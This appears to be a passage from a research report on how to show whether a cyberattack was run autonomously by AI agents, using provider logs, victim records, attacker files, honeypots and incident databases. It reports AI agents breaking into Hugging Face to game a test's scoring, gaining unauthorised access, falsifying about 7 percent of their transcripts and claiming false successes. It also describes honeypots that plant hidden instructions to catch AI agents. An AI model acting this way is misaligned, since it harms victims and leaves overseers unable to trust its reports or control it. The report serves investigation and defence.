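A claim of full autonomy is easier to refute than to confirm. A single message in which a person approves the break-in shows that a person was in the loop. To confirm the claim, an investigator has to show that no such message exists, which requires records of every place where a person could have stepped in.

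### What a model provider can see

A model provider's records of prompts and tool calls cover only its own models, so they leave out what attackers do by hand or with another company's model. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite a campaign in which attackers used the open model DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder work of assessing flaws and running attack tools. They expect attackers to split operations this way more often. If an attacker runs an open model on private computers, no provider has a record of it.

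An operation that uses models from several companies can look more autonomous than it was. Suppose an attack consists of 1,000 actions, of which one company's model carries out 600, another company's model 300 and a person 100. AI carries out 90 percent of the actions, but each company sees only its own model's actions, so its model appears to have done everything.

Providers also have trouble connecting the records they have. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session, but it can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session. API customers write their own scaffolds, and the provider may not be able to see the points where a scaffold waits for a human decision. If the software waits for the operator to press a button before each break-in, the provider sees only a pause between requests. A provider can also mistake automation for human involvement, because a scaffold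 can automatically send text that looks like a prompt from a person.

Good records are useful only if somebody examines them. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but did not know for more than a week that they were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the delay from a talk the company gave. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

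According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, Anthropic had to search that many records to find four of its own security tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One of these tests took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover the access until August.

### What a victim can see

A victim's records show what reached its systems, but usually not who chose each action. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the July attack as AI-driven "end to end" when the company did not know which model was involved. The company had good evidence that software was carrying out the steps, since it had recorded more than 17,000 events across many short-lived systems. But those events could have looked the same if a criminal had told the agents to break into Hugging Face.

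Hugging Face later recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it matched about 17,600 actions with its own records. The company still had to infer the motive, and concluded that the attackers wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' recorded reasoning, found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked. Both explanations involve cheating on the test, but only the agents' reasoning could show which kind they intended.

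*Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, relies on even less evidence. HiddenLayer's researchers retrieved 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories over less than nine hours. The files showed that the agents had wasted a lot of effort. For example, they had built the same login procedure at least three times and guessed filenames that a directory listing would have given them.

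HiddenLayer judged from the files that the attacker was very capable but had limited memory and no coherent strategy. It could not tell whether the cause was a small memory, systems that reset between runs, or several copies of a model working in parallel. METR's transcripts showed that hundreds of agents were working in parallel and giving one another assignments. HiddenLayer had listed the right explanation, but it could not have identified it from the files alone.

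### The Kargu-2 drone in Libya

Military investigators met the same difficulty before AI agents existed. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported in 2021 that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down and attacked the convoys. It added that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets presented this as possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people.

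The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. The panel listed the kinds of weapon with an "or" between them, which left unclear which kind had carried out any particular attack. It also published no record of how a Kargu-2 was operating when it struck.

Wreckage can identify a drone and damage can show what it hit, but neither can show whether a person picked the target on a screen, because the explosion is the same either way. The control station's log or a recording of the video link could settle the question. Similarly, recovered hacking software with an autonomous mode shows what an attacker could have done, but not which mode the attacker used.

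### Files from the attacker's machine

The attacker's own files can show the actions taken and the instructions behind them. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep prompt logs on the computers that run them, and attackers sometimes leave those computers exposed. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, analysed a large collection of these files in 2026. It could study only attackers who made mistakes, so careful operators are probably under-represented.

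In one case, a Chinese-speaking operator's two long sessions contained more than 4,200 tool actions, or about 2,100 per session. In another, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker's 64 sessions contained more than 500 shell commands, or about eight per session, although this count leaves out other kinds of actions. In their prompts, both operators often stated only the result they wanted and let the AI work out how to get it, so they seem to have differed less in how much they delegated than in the number of actions per session.

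Configuration files can show what an attacker delegated to an AI even when the prompts are missing. Talos recovered no AI conversations from an attacker who collected passwords and access keys from web servers, but it found a permission file listing 121 command patterns that the AI could run without asking, including commands that tested whether stolen keys worked. It also found a file with instructions for the AI to start at least three research agents before writing code for any new service.

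These files show which actions the attacker had allowed the AI to take without asking for approval. They don't show how often the AI used each permission or whether the attacker was watching when it did. How the list was made would also matter. Some coding agents add a pattern whenever the user chooses not to be asked again, so the 121 entries could be left over from dozens of separate approvals. The attacker could also have copied the whole list from somebody else in a few seconds.

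Finding an AI agent on an attacker's machine doesn't prove that the agent carried out the attack. Talos studied a Turkish-speaking operator who had secretly installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers, with up to 582 of them connected at once. The operator used AI throughout their servers, but none of the recovered conversations linked it directly to the mining tools. The operator had also written prompts about a team of AI workers that would take orders over Telegram, but Talos found no sign that the team ever ran.

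Prompt logs may not show what happened outside the session. In one bulk-email case, the logs showed that an AI had drafted a series of campaign messages but not whether anyone had sent them. In another case, the attacker's agent kept a diary of its actions against victims. Such a diary is useful evidence, but investigators should check it against the victims' records because agents sometimes report successes that never happened.

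Investigators also need to check that the files belong to the attacker. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who ran AI agents on someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion and gave researchers a copy of the working directory, from which they recovered the prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. The attacker had copied a Claude agent that had previously belonged to a software developer, so any permissions or old sessions that came with it could reflect the developer's choices.

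### Could something else have left the same traces?

Without the attacker's files, investigators often rely on signs in the attack itself. Each of the most common signs has other possible explanations.

| Trace | Could an ordinary script leave it? | Could a person using AI leave it? | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | Yes | Yes, by running code that an AI wrote earlier | Whether each action depends on the result of the last |
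| Quick recovery from an error | Yes, if the programmer foresaw the error | Yes, but passing the error to the AI takes time | How soon a correction specific to that error appears |
| Comments explaining the code | Yes, if an AI wrote the script | Yes | Whether the comments mention things discovered during the attack |
| Mistaken facts | Yes, if the programmer made the mistake | Yes, if the person doesn't check the AI's work | Whether an attentive operator would have let the mistake through |

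Speed is the weakest of these signs. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed took place over about 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. A team of people working in shifts could keep up that pace. Bursts of rapid actions are more informative, but only if the attacker also responds to what it finds.

Quick recovery is stronger evidence, especially when it is as fast and specific as the JadePuffer agent's 31-second correction. But a failure to adapt doesn't rule out an AI. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used one exploit on six copies of the same service within six minutes and got identical output, which looks very much like a script.

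Explanatory comments in code are evidence of who wrote it, but not of who ran it. A person may ask an AI for a program and run it by hand days later. A comment about a password the attacker found two minutes earlier is more useful, because it shows that the code was written during the attack.

Mistakes are the hardest sign to interpret. The French speaker's tools contained features that did not work and inaccurate labels for security flaws, and Talos treated these partly as signs of the operator's limited skill. They could also be AI errors that nobody corrected. JadePuffer's payment address is better evidence that nobody was checking, but only if it was a mistake.

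AI mistakes are also becoming less common. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers received many AI-written reports of imaginary flaws in 2025. By April 2026, the maintainers were receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI tools became common. An investigator who identifies agents by their mistakes will therefore miss the better agents.

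The strength of any trace can be expressed as a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = P(trace | unattended agent) / P(trace | alternative)

A trace's likelihood ratio is the probability of finding it if an agent worked unattended, divided by the probability of finding it otherwise. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that an agent worked unattended. If 80 percent of unattended agents would recover from an error within a minute, but only 20 percent of supervised ones would, the ratio is 4, and finding such a recovery makes the odds even. If 90 percent of both kinds would write explanatory comments, the ratio is 1, and finding comments leaves the odds unchanged.

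Nobody has measured these percentages for real attacks, so an investigator can only estimate them. Multiplying the ratios for two traces as though they were independent is also wrong if the traces have the same cause. For example, a fast model will tend to produce both a high rate of actions and quick recoveries, so the second trace adds less evidence than it seems to.

### Honeypots that test for agents

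Defenders can collect better evidence by controlling what the attacker sees. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any connection to it is suspicious. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) introduced one designed to detect AI agents. It adds two tests to a common decoy for remote logins. The first hides instructions to run an unusual command in what the decoy displays. A language model may obey them, but an ordinary bot will ignore them and a person is unlikely to follow them. The second measures response times, because agents reply faster than people.

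In December 2025, Palisade Research's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed about 16.6 million interactions. In 14 of them, the visitor had obeyed the hidden instructions, and in three of those it had also responded at machine speed. By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the total had passed 21 million, but the counts of 14 and three had not changed.

The dashboard lists 14 potential agents, but it seems to count attempts. The 14 attempts came from only seven addresses, two of which made four attempts each, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents.

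If the hidden-instruction test wrongly flagged one in every 1.5 million attempts, it would produce 14 false alarms in 21 million. The three cases that passed both tests are therefore much better evidence than the other 11.

The honeypot could also miss many agents. A well-trained agent may ignore the hidden instructions, and one that waits for a person's approval may respond too slowly to pass the timing test. The honeypot attracts mainly opportunistic scanning, whereas a group like GTG-1002 chooses its targets and would have no reason to visit. The results suggest that fully autonomous agents were rare in this kind of traffic up to early 2026, but they are weak evidence about targeted attacks.

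Another experiment relied more on behaviour. daily.dev, a site for software developers, summarises a study in which a decoy website received 58 requests in 19 minutes. The researcher judged the visitor to be an AI agent because it switched between tools, picked out fake passwords hidden in the page's code and changed strategy partway through. A person could also send one request every 20 seconds, the average rate here, so the case depends on how the visitor adapted and on the pattern of bursts in its requests. The requests may not all have come from one visitor, because they came through an exit point of Tor, an anonymity network whose users share exit addresses.

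### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outside investigators can check a company's records if the company gives them access. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, studying the Hugging Face attack. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

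The return visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that this left gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. METR tested whether this set was complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, it had a record of slightly more than 90 percent of the activity.

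Random samples work well for estimating how much of a record is missing, but they can easily miss a few important human decisions. Suppose an attack has 6,000 actions, six of which needed a person's approval, and an outside auditor examines a random 5 percent of the actions. The chance of missing all six approvals is about 0.95⁶, or 74 percent. An auditor checking for human control should therefore search the whole record for human messages and use random samples only to check that the search works.

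Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR could not read everything itself and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. It describes these agents as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were studying, and one did not make clear that an action was malicious.

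The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced this risk. People made errors too. METR at first thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. A mistake like that could easily mislead anyone trying to establish who gave the orders.

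About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified records, so investigators should compare an agent's log with records the agent could not change, such as the victim's.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, none of which covered the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI, because METR saw the unredacted transcripts.

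METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that trying not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The arrangement is less independent than an audit that a company can't refuse, but it produced findings embarrassing to OpenAI.

In July, METR asked for outsiders to have more access, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of training data and the ability to run every model involved (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model, which the company had locked away after the attack. Running it would help explain why the agents behaved as they did, but complete transcripts matter more for establishing who chose the target.

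### Records that reveal tampering

A hash chain can make later changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different code. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking such codes to prove when someone had created a document. For a log, the calculation is:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

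Here rₙ is record number n, H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the code for the previous record. If someone alters record 400 in a log of 1,000, its code and the 600 after it no longer match. That person could recalculate all 601 codes, so the company must regularly give the latest code to an outsider who keeps a copy.

A chain of this kind would have helped METR. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. A code deposited with an outsider on 13 July would have shown whether messages posted by then were later changed.

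Companies could use the same method to support claims about attacks without publishing sensitive logs. If Anthropic had deposited a code for its GTG-1002 records in September 2025, an auditor could now verify that they hadn't changed. But criminals won't keep a hash chain for investigators, and a hash chain can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded everything.

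Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose identifiers for AI agents that other computers could verify cryptographically. An agent contacting a power company, for example, would present its identifier, and the company would log the visit. Attackers would avoid using their own identifiers, but a system could treat agents without one as suspicious. An identifier would show which agent acted and who was responsible for it, but not whether a person had approved the action. The researchers also propose an exchange where model providers and cloud companies would share warning signs, which could help piece together attacks that use several models.

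### A ladder of evidence

These kinds of evidence can be ranked by how much they allow someone else to check.

| Rung | Evidence | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bare assertion | Only that someone makes the claim | A headline that AI did "90 percent" of an attack |
| 2 | An assertion with a description of the evidence | Whether the claim makes sense | Anthropic's figure for GTG-1002 |
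| 3 | Traces of the attack that others can examine | Which steps software probably carried out | JadePuffer |
| 4 | The attacker's prompts, settings or logs | Who made the recorded decisions | The Mexican breach; the cases Talos studied |
| 5 | Attacker's and victim's records that match | That the recorded actions really happened | Hugging Face's timeline |
| 6 | Logs that outsiders have checked for errors and gaps | Whether important human decisions are likely to be missing | METR's investigation |

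The ladder ranks how well the evidence supports a claim, not how autonomous the operation was. Evidence from rung 4 is often enough to refute a claim of full autonomy, because one genuine instruction from the operator disproves it. Confirming such a claim usually requires evidence from rung 6.

Investigators may have stronger evidence than their readers do. Gambit Security had files from the Mexican attacker's servers, but someone who reads only a summary of its report has an assertion and a description of the evidence. If investigators published a sample of timestamped prompts, with names and attack code removed, readers could check at least part of the claim.

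A single incident can be on different rungs for different questions. METR's work puts the agents' choice of Hugging Face on rung 6. The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems is only on rung 2, because METR did not investigate it and the public has to rely on OpenAI's account.

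## What do incident records capture about autonomy today?

Few attacks will get an investigation like METR's. Most end up as a row in a database or a form sent to a regulator, so anyone who later wants to count autonomous attacks will depend on what those records contain. Some records have a field for autonomy, but it is usually optional, no longer in use, or about the product instead of the event.

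### 832 banned accounts

In their June 2026 study, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

Each observation, which Guru and colleagues call an "action", is probably one technique that one account used rather than an individual command, because accounts average about 17 observations and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. GTG-1002 sent Claude thousands of requests but used only 30 techniques. Nobody could calculate an action share or an intervention rate from this kind of data.

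The data shows where in an attack people use AI. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to write malware, and only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. But these counts don't distinguish levels of autonomy. An attacker who asks Claude for one command at a time would be counted among the 54, as would one whose agent explores the network overnight without supervision.

The number of techniques is no better a guide. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many as GTG-1002, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. The number also varied little with the attacker's skill. According to Anthropic's summary, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

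### What the risk score measures

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, warning signs from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's ability to help with the requested harm, and an interface that could automate actions |
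| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential harm |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add the components instead to catch incomplete cases, such as a novice with no bad intentions who accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself. They describe the result as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

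The score does not measure autonomy either. Suppose a spy steals plans from a power company and approves every command that Claude Code runs. The spy might score 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 25 for impact, for a total of 85. A teenager whose agent breaks into an abandoned test server overnight, without any help, might score 10, 30 and 5, for a total of 45. The teenager's operation was more autonomous but has a much lower score.

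GTG-1002 scored 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to the way its scaffold chained techniques together. But an account scores 100 only with full marks on all three parts, so 65 of the points came from threat and impact. The other 35 include points for the interface's potential to automate actions, whether or not the attacker used that potential. Claude Code, which 80 percent of the attackers in the study misused, is among the interfaces that score highest on this.

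### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 percent in the second six months. The score doesn't measure autonomy, so this rise can't establish the conclusion in Anthropic's summary that cyberattacks are becoming more autonomous. It may not even show that attackers became more dangerous.

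Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. They also included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to match to the catalogue. Together, these two effects could produce the whole increase. Suppose there are 100 riskier attackers and 200 less risky ones in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic gets enough detail on half of each group, so 50 of the 150 included accounts, or 33 percent, are riskier. In the second half, with better monitoring, it gets enough detail on 90 of the riskier attackers but only 70 of the others. The riskier share rises to 90 out of 160, or 56 percent, although the attackers haven't changed.

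The share of accounts above a threshold can also jump when scores rise only slightly. If a fifth of the accounts were just below the medium-risk threshold, two or three more points each would push them all over it. Comparing the average scores for the two halves would show whether this happened. A shift towards Claude Code is a less likely explanation, because Guru and colleagues found that scores hardly differed between interfaces.

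The change in techniques is better evidence that attackers' behaviour changed. Searching for accounts inside a network became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent more common, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent. Attackers seem to be using AI more after they break in, when they have to adapt to an unfamiliar network. But better monitoring could have made those later stages easier to see, and an ordinary script can also automate data theft.

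### MITRE's catalogue

ATT&CK gives each technique an identifier so that analysts can compare attacks that different companies describe. At the time of their study, Guru and colleagues found no identifier for AI that chains the stages of an attack together, decides where to go next, selects its own targets or acts without human intervention. They proposed new categories for such behaviour, and Anthropic began discussing changes with MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK.

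In August 2026, MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques, four fewer than Anthropic had counted. One of them records that the attackers obtained access to an AI, but the entry has no field for how independently the AI worked. The statement that the agents operated "with minimal human involvement" is in the introductory text, and the fact that the attackers reviewed and approved Claude's report before the data left is in a note beside one of the data-theft techniques. An analyst who downloads only the identifiers to compare hundreds of campaigns will miss both of these details.

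MITRE has changed the catalogue since June. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for the breach of Mexican government agencies, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). The main section, on company networks, now has 227 techniques, up from 222 in MITRE's April *Updates* (2026). The gap that Guru and colleagues described may therefore be smaller now.

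MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks involving AI systems, which includes an entry for deploying an AI agent. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, attackers may disable user interactions so that nothing blocks the agent, and the agent may choose how to achieve their goals. The entry requires neither, so it would also cover an agent that asked permission at every step. Similarly, any new identifier for AI orchestration could record that attackers used orchestration, but not how often they stepped in.

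### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. Between June 2022 and June 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, coded nearly 300 of its incidents in a standard form. The form includes a field called "Autonomy Level", which AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* introduces with the question "How autonomously did the technology operate at the time of the incident?" There are three possible levels:

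- Level 1: the system operates with no human oversight at the time.
- Level 2: the system acts, but a person is watching and can override it.
- Level 3: the system makes suggestions, and a person chooses whether to follow them.

On this scale, 1 is the most autonomous, the reverse of most autonomy scales. The question suits an investigator because it concerns the event. Two people coded each incident independently, so CSET could check how well they agreed.

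CSET's autonomy levels depend almost entirely on human oversight. A spam filter that deletes messages unsupervised would be at level 1, "fully autonomous", even though it makes only one narrow kind of decision. The levels also leave out who set the goal. CSET stopped coding incidents more than a year before the GTG-1002 campaign, so its data can't be used to tell whether attacks by AI agents have become more autonomous.

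According to its *List of taxonomies*, the AI Incident Database also uses a classification from the MIT AI Risk Repository that records whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible for a risk. Responsibility is hard to assign when people chose the victim of an attack and an AI did the rest. The MIT AI Risk Repository separately rates autonomy, novelty and imminence in its national-security assessment of each incident.

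### Forms for regulators

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria that governments could use in their own forms. Criterion 26 is "Maximum autonomy level of AI system(s)", and its possible answers are the four levels of the OECD scale described earlier, from recommending actions to acting with no human involvement. It is not one of the seven mandatory criteria, although a government could make it mandatory.

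The word "maximum" is a bigger problem. Claude Code can run with or without a person's approval, so its maximum autonomy level is the same in every incident. The field would have the same value whether someone approved each command in an attack or nobody approved anything. Recording the level at the time of the incident would avoid this.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. When the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft reporting template in September 2025, these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has no field for autonomy. The closest field is 3.2b, "Operator of system at the time of the incident", which has one box for a professional user and another for anyone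 else. It identifies who was using the system but not what they decided. Providers could describe those decisions in field 3.1a, a free-text account of what went wrong, its effects and its likely cause, but nothing in the template prompts them to.

A general coding agent such as Claude Code would probably not count as a high-risk system. In November 2025 the Commission published a second template, for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). It follows the EU's code of practice for such models, under which companies report the chain of events and analyse the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. Such a report could reveal who directed an attack, if the company has the records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes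 that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to include embarrassing details.

California comes closest to writing autonomy into law. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. The catastrophic risks it defines include a model carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". But the definition covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. None of the attacks described so far is known to have caused harm on that scale, so a developer could decide it had nothing to report under this definition.

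The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. They do not have to state how much people directed the model. Developers and members of the public submit these reports confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, which Johnson (2025), writing for CalMatters, thought might clarify how far models act without human direction. But the summary will be anonymised, so outsiders may be unable to match its incidents to attacks they already know about.

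Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents against ten cases, including cyberattacks and incidents with several agents. They found that common ways of designing such criteria cause systematic under-detection. If autonomous attacks tend to fall below a reporting threshold, a count of reports will understate their number, even if the reporting form describes autonomy well.

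### The 30-second rule for car crashes

The US rule on crashes of automated vehicles has a much more precise test. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash (*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025). NHTSA was still using this test in 2026. The order covers both self-driving systems and level 2 systems, in which the driver must still watch the road.

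The 30-second window covers crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel just before impact. If the automation switches off ten seconds before a collision, the company must still report the collision. "Engaged" also includes a failed attempt to switch the system on during the window. The rule therefore avoids one weakness of California's old disengagement reports, in which the count depended on how cautious the test driver was.

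The rule does not establish who or what caused the crash, or who was driving at impact. A person could have driven the whole way and pressed the button once without success. A similar rule for cyberattacks would also need a fixed moment to count back from. A car crash has an obvious one, but an intrusion could have several, such as the break-in, the data theft and the ransom demand, and an AI might be active at one and not at another.

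NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sorts crashes by the type of automation engaged and explains why the totals are hard to compare. Three of its reasons would also apply to a database of AI-driven attacks.

- The reporting threshold differs. Companies must report some crashes of self-driving cars that caused only property damage, but a level 2 crash has to involve something more serious, such as a death or an inflated air bag. More automated cars would therefore produce more reports even if they crashed equally often.
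- Some companies see more than others. A maker whose cars transmit detailed data will learn of crashes that another maker hears about only if the owner complains.
- Companies don't have to report how far their cars drove. Forty crashes in 10 million miles is a lower rate than ten crashes in 1 million, but the first company looks four times worse in a simple count.

The third problem would be harder to solve for cyberattacks than for cars, because a regulator could require carmakers to report their mileage, but no one can make criminals report how many attacks they attempted.

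### Two attacks in four fields

Filling in the fields for two known attacks shows how well the fields would distinguish one attack from the other. The entries are only illustrations, because NHTSA and the European Commission did not design their questions for cyberattacks.

| Field | GTG-1002 | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| CSET: autonomy at the time | 3 at the approvals, 1 or 2 between them | 1, or 2 if someone at OpenAI was watching and could intervene |
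| OECD: maximum autonomy of the system | High | High |
| EU: operator at the time | Other (a state-sponsored group) | Professional user (OpenAI) |
| Crash rule, adapted: AI active shortly before the data theft | Yes | Yes |

Only CSET's field reflects the difference in human direction, and only if the person coding GTG-1002 can enter more than one level. The entries in the EU field also differ, but they are misleading because a regulator might conclude that a professional was directing the attack on Hugging Face. None of the four fields shows that people chose the targets in one case and AI agents chose the target in the other.

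### What an investigation needs

Better fields in incident records would help only if someone had the information to fill them in. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes rely too much on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's recorded reasoning. They divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups: factors in the system itself, such as its training data; factors in the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page the agent reads; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding what the user wants.

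They write that to tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They recommend that developers and the organisations deploying agents keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

An investigator could answer most questions about autonomy from the same material, provided the logs include the user's prompts. But the framework is designed for finding causes, so an investigator could explain why an agent misread a request without recording who chose the target. In a criminal attack, the organisation deploying the agent is also the attacker, so only the developer is likely to follow the recommendations.

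## Which measures would best track rising autonomy?

Better forms would help show a trend only if each field meant the same thing in every report. A measure of autonomy should therefore pass five tests.

- An investigator can define it in advance, before knowing how an incident turned out.
- The person reporting the incident can observe it, or can say that they couldn't.
- It is hard to inflate, whether by accident or to impress readers.
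- It gives comparable results when different companies use it.
- It doesn't move merely because models become faster or operators run more of them in parallel.

OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability is an example of a definition written in advance. A model reaches it if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Words such as "many" and "hardened" still leave room for judgement, and the threshold describes what a model can do, so it can't be used to grade an incident.

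Besides passing all five tests, a measure has to concern who did the work or directed it. The day of the week on which an attack began would easily pass the tests, but it has nothing to do with autonomy.

### Seven candidates

Most of the candidate measures have appeared already, but two need defining. Interventions per objective is the number of times a person stepped in, divided by the number of objectives the agent pursued, such as gaining a foothold or copying a database. The human working time of the longest unaided stage is how long a skilled person would have needed for the largest piece of work the agent did between two interventions. The judgements in the table were made for this report.

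| Measure | Defined in advance? | Observable? | Hard to inflate? | Comparable across companies? | Unmoved by speed and parallel running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action share | Yes | Partly: a provider sees only its own model | No: a wasteful agent scores higher | No: companies log different units | No: extra agents add AI actions but no human ones |
| Interventions per objective | Yes, with a fixed list of objectives | Partly: prompt logs show them, victims' logs don't | Partly: one long instruction can replace ten short ones | Partly: companies must agree on the objectives | Yes |
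| Longest unattended stretch | Yes | Partly: API records may not show when a person stepped in | No: a stuck agent can run for hours | Partly: companies may time it differently | No: it shortens as models speed up |
| Fan-out | Yes | Rarely: attention leaves little record | No: an operator can start agents that achieve nothing | No: it depends on the number of targets | No: it changes with both |
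| Decision profile | Yes, with a fixed list of decisions | Partly: some decisions will stay unknown | Mostly: extra commands don't add decisions | Yes, if everyone uses the same list | Yes |
| Recovery from failure without help | Partly: someone must define a failure | Partly: victims see the recovery but not always who helped | Partly: careless mistakes create easy recoveries | Partly: some networks cause more failures | Mostly: extra agents create more chances to recover |
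| Human working time of the longest unaided stage | Yes | Partly: it needs logs and an expert's estimate | Mostly: wasted work adds nothing | Partly: experts' estimates differ | Mostly: more attempts can still raise it |

The decision profile tracks rising autonomy best, followed by interventions per objective and human working time. Together they cover who made the decisions, how often people stepped in, and how much work the agent did alone.

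Suppose an agent maps a network and finds a way in without help. The job takes the agent four hours and would take a skilled person twelve. A newer model does the same job in one hour. The unattended stretch falls from four hours to one, although nobody is supervising the agent any more closely. If each job needs a ten-minute review, fan-out falls from 25 to 7. The human working time for the job stays at twelve hours.

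Interventions per objective would not change either. If the operator stepped in six times while the agent pursued three objectives, the figure is two for both models. It would also be two for an agent that wasted half its commands, whereas a rate per 100 actions would make that agent look more independent. Investigators should also report how many objectives the agent reached, because an agent that nobody helps may fail at all of them.

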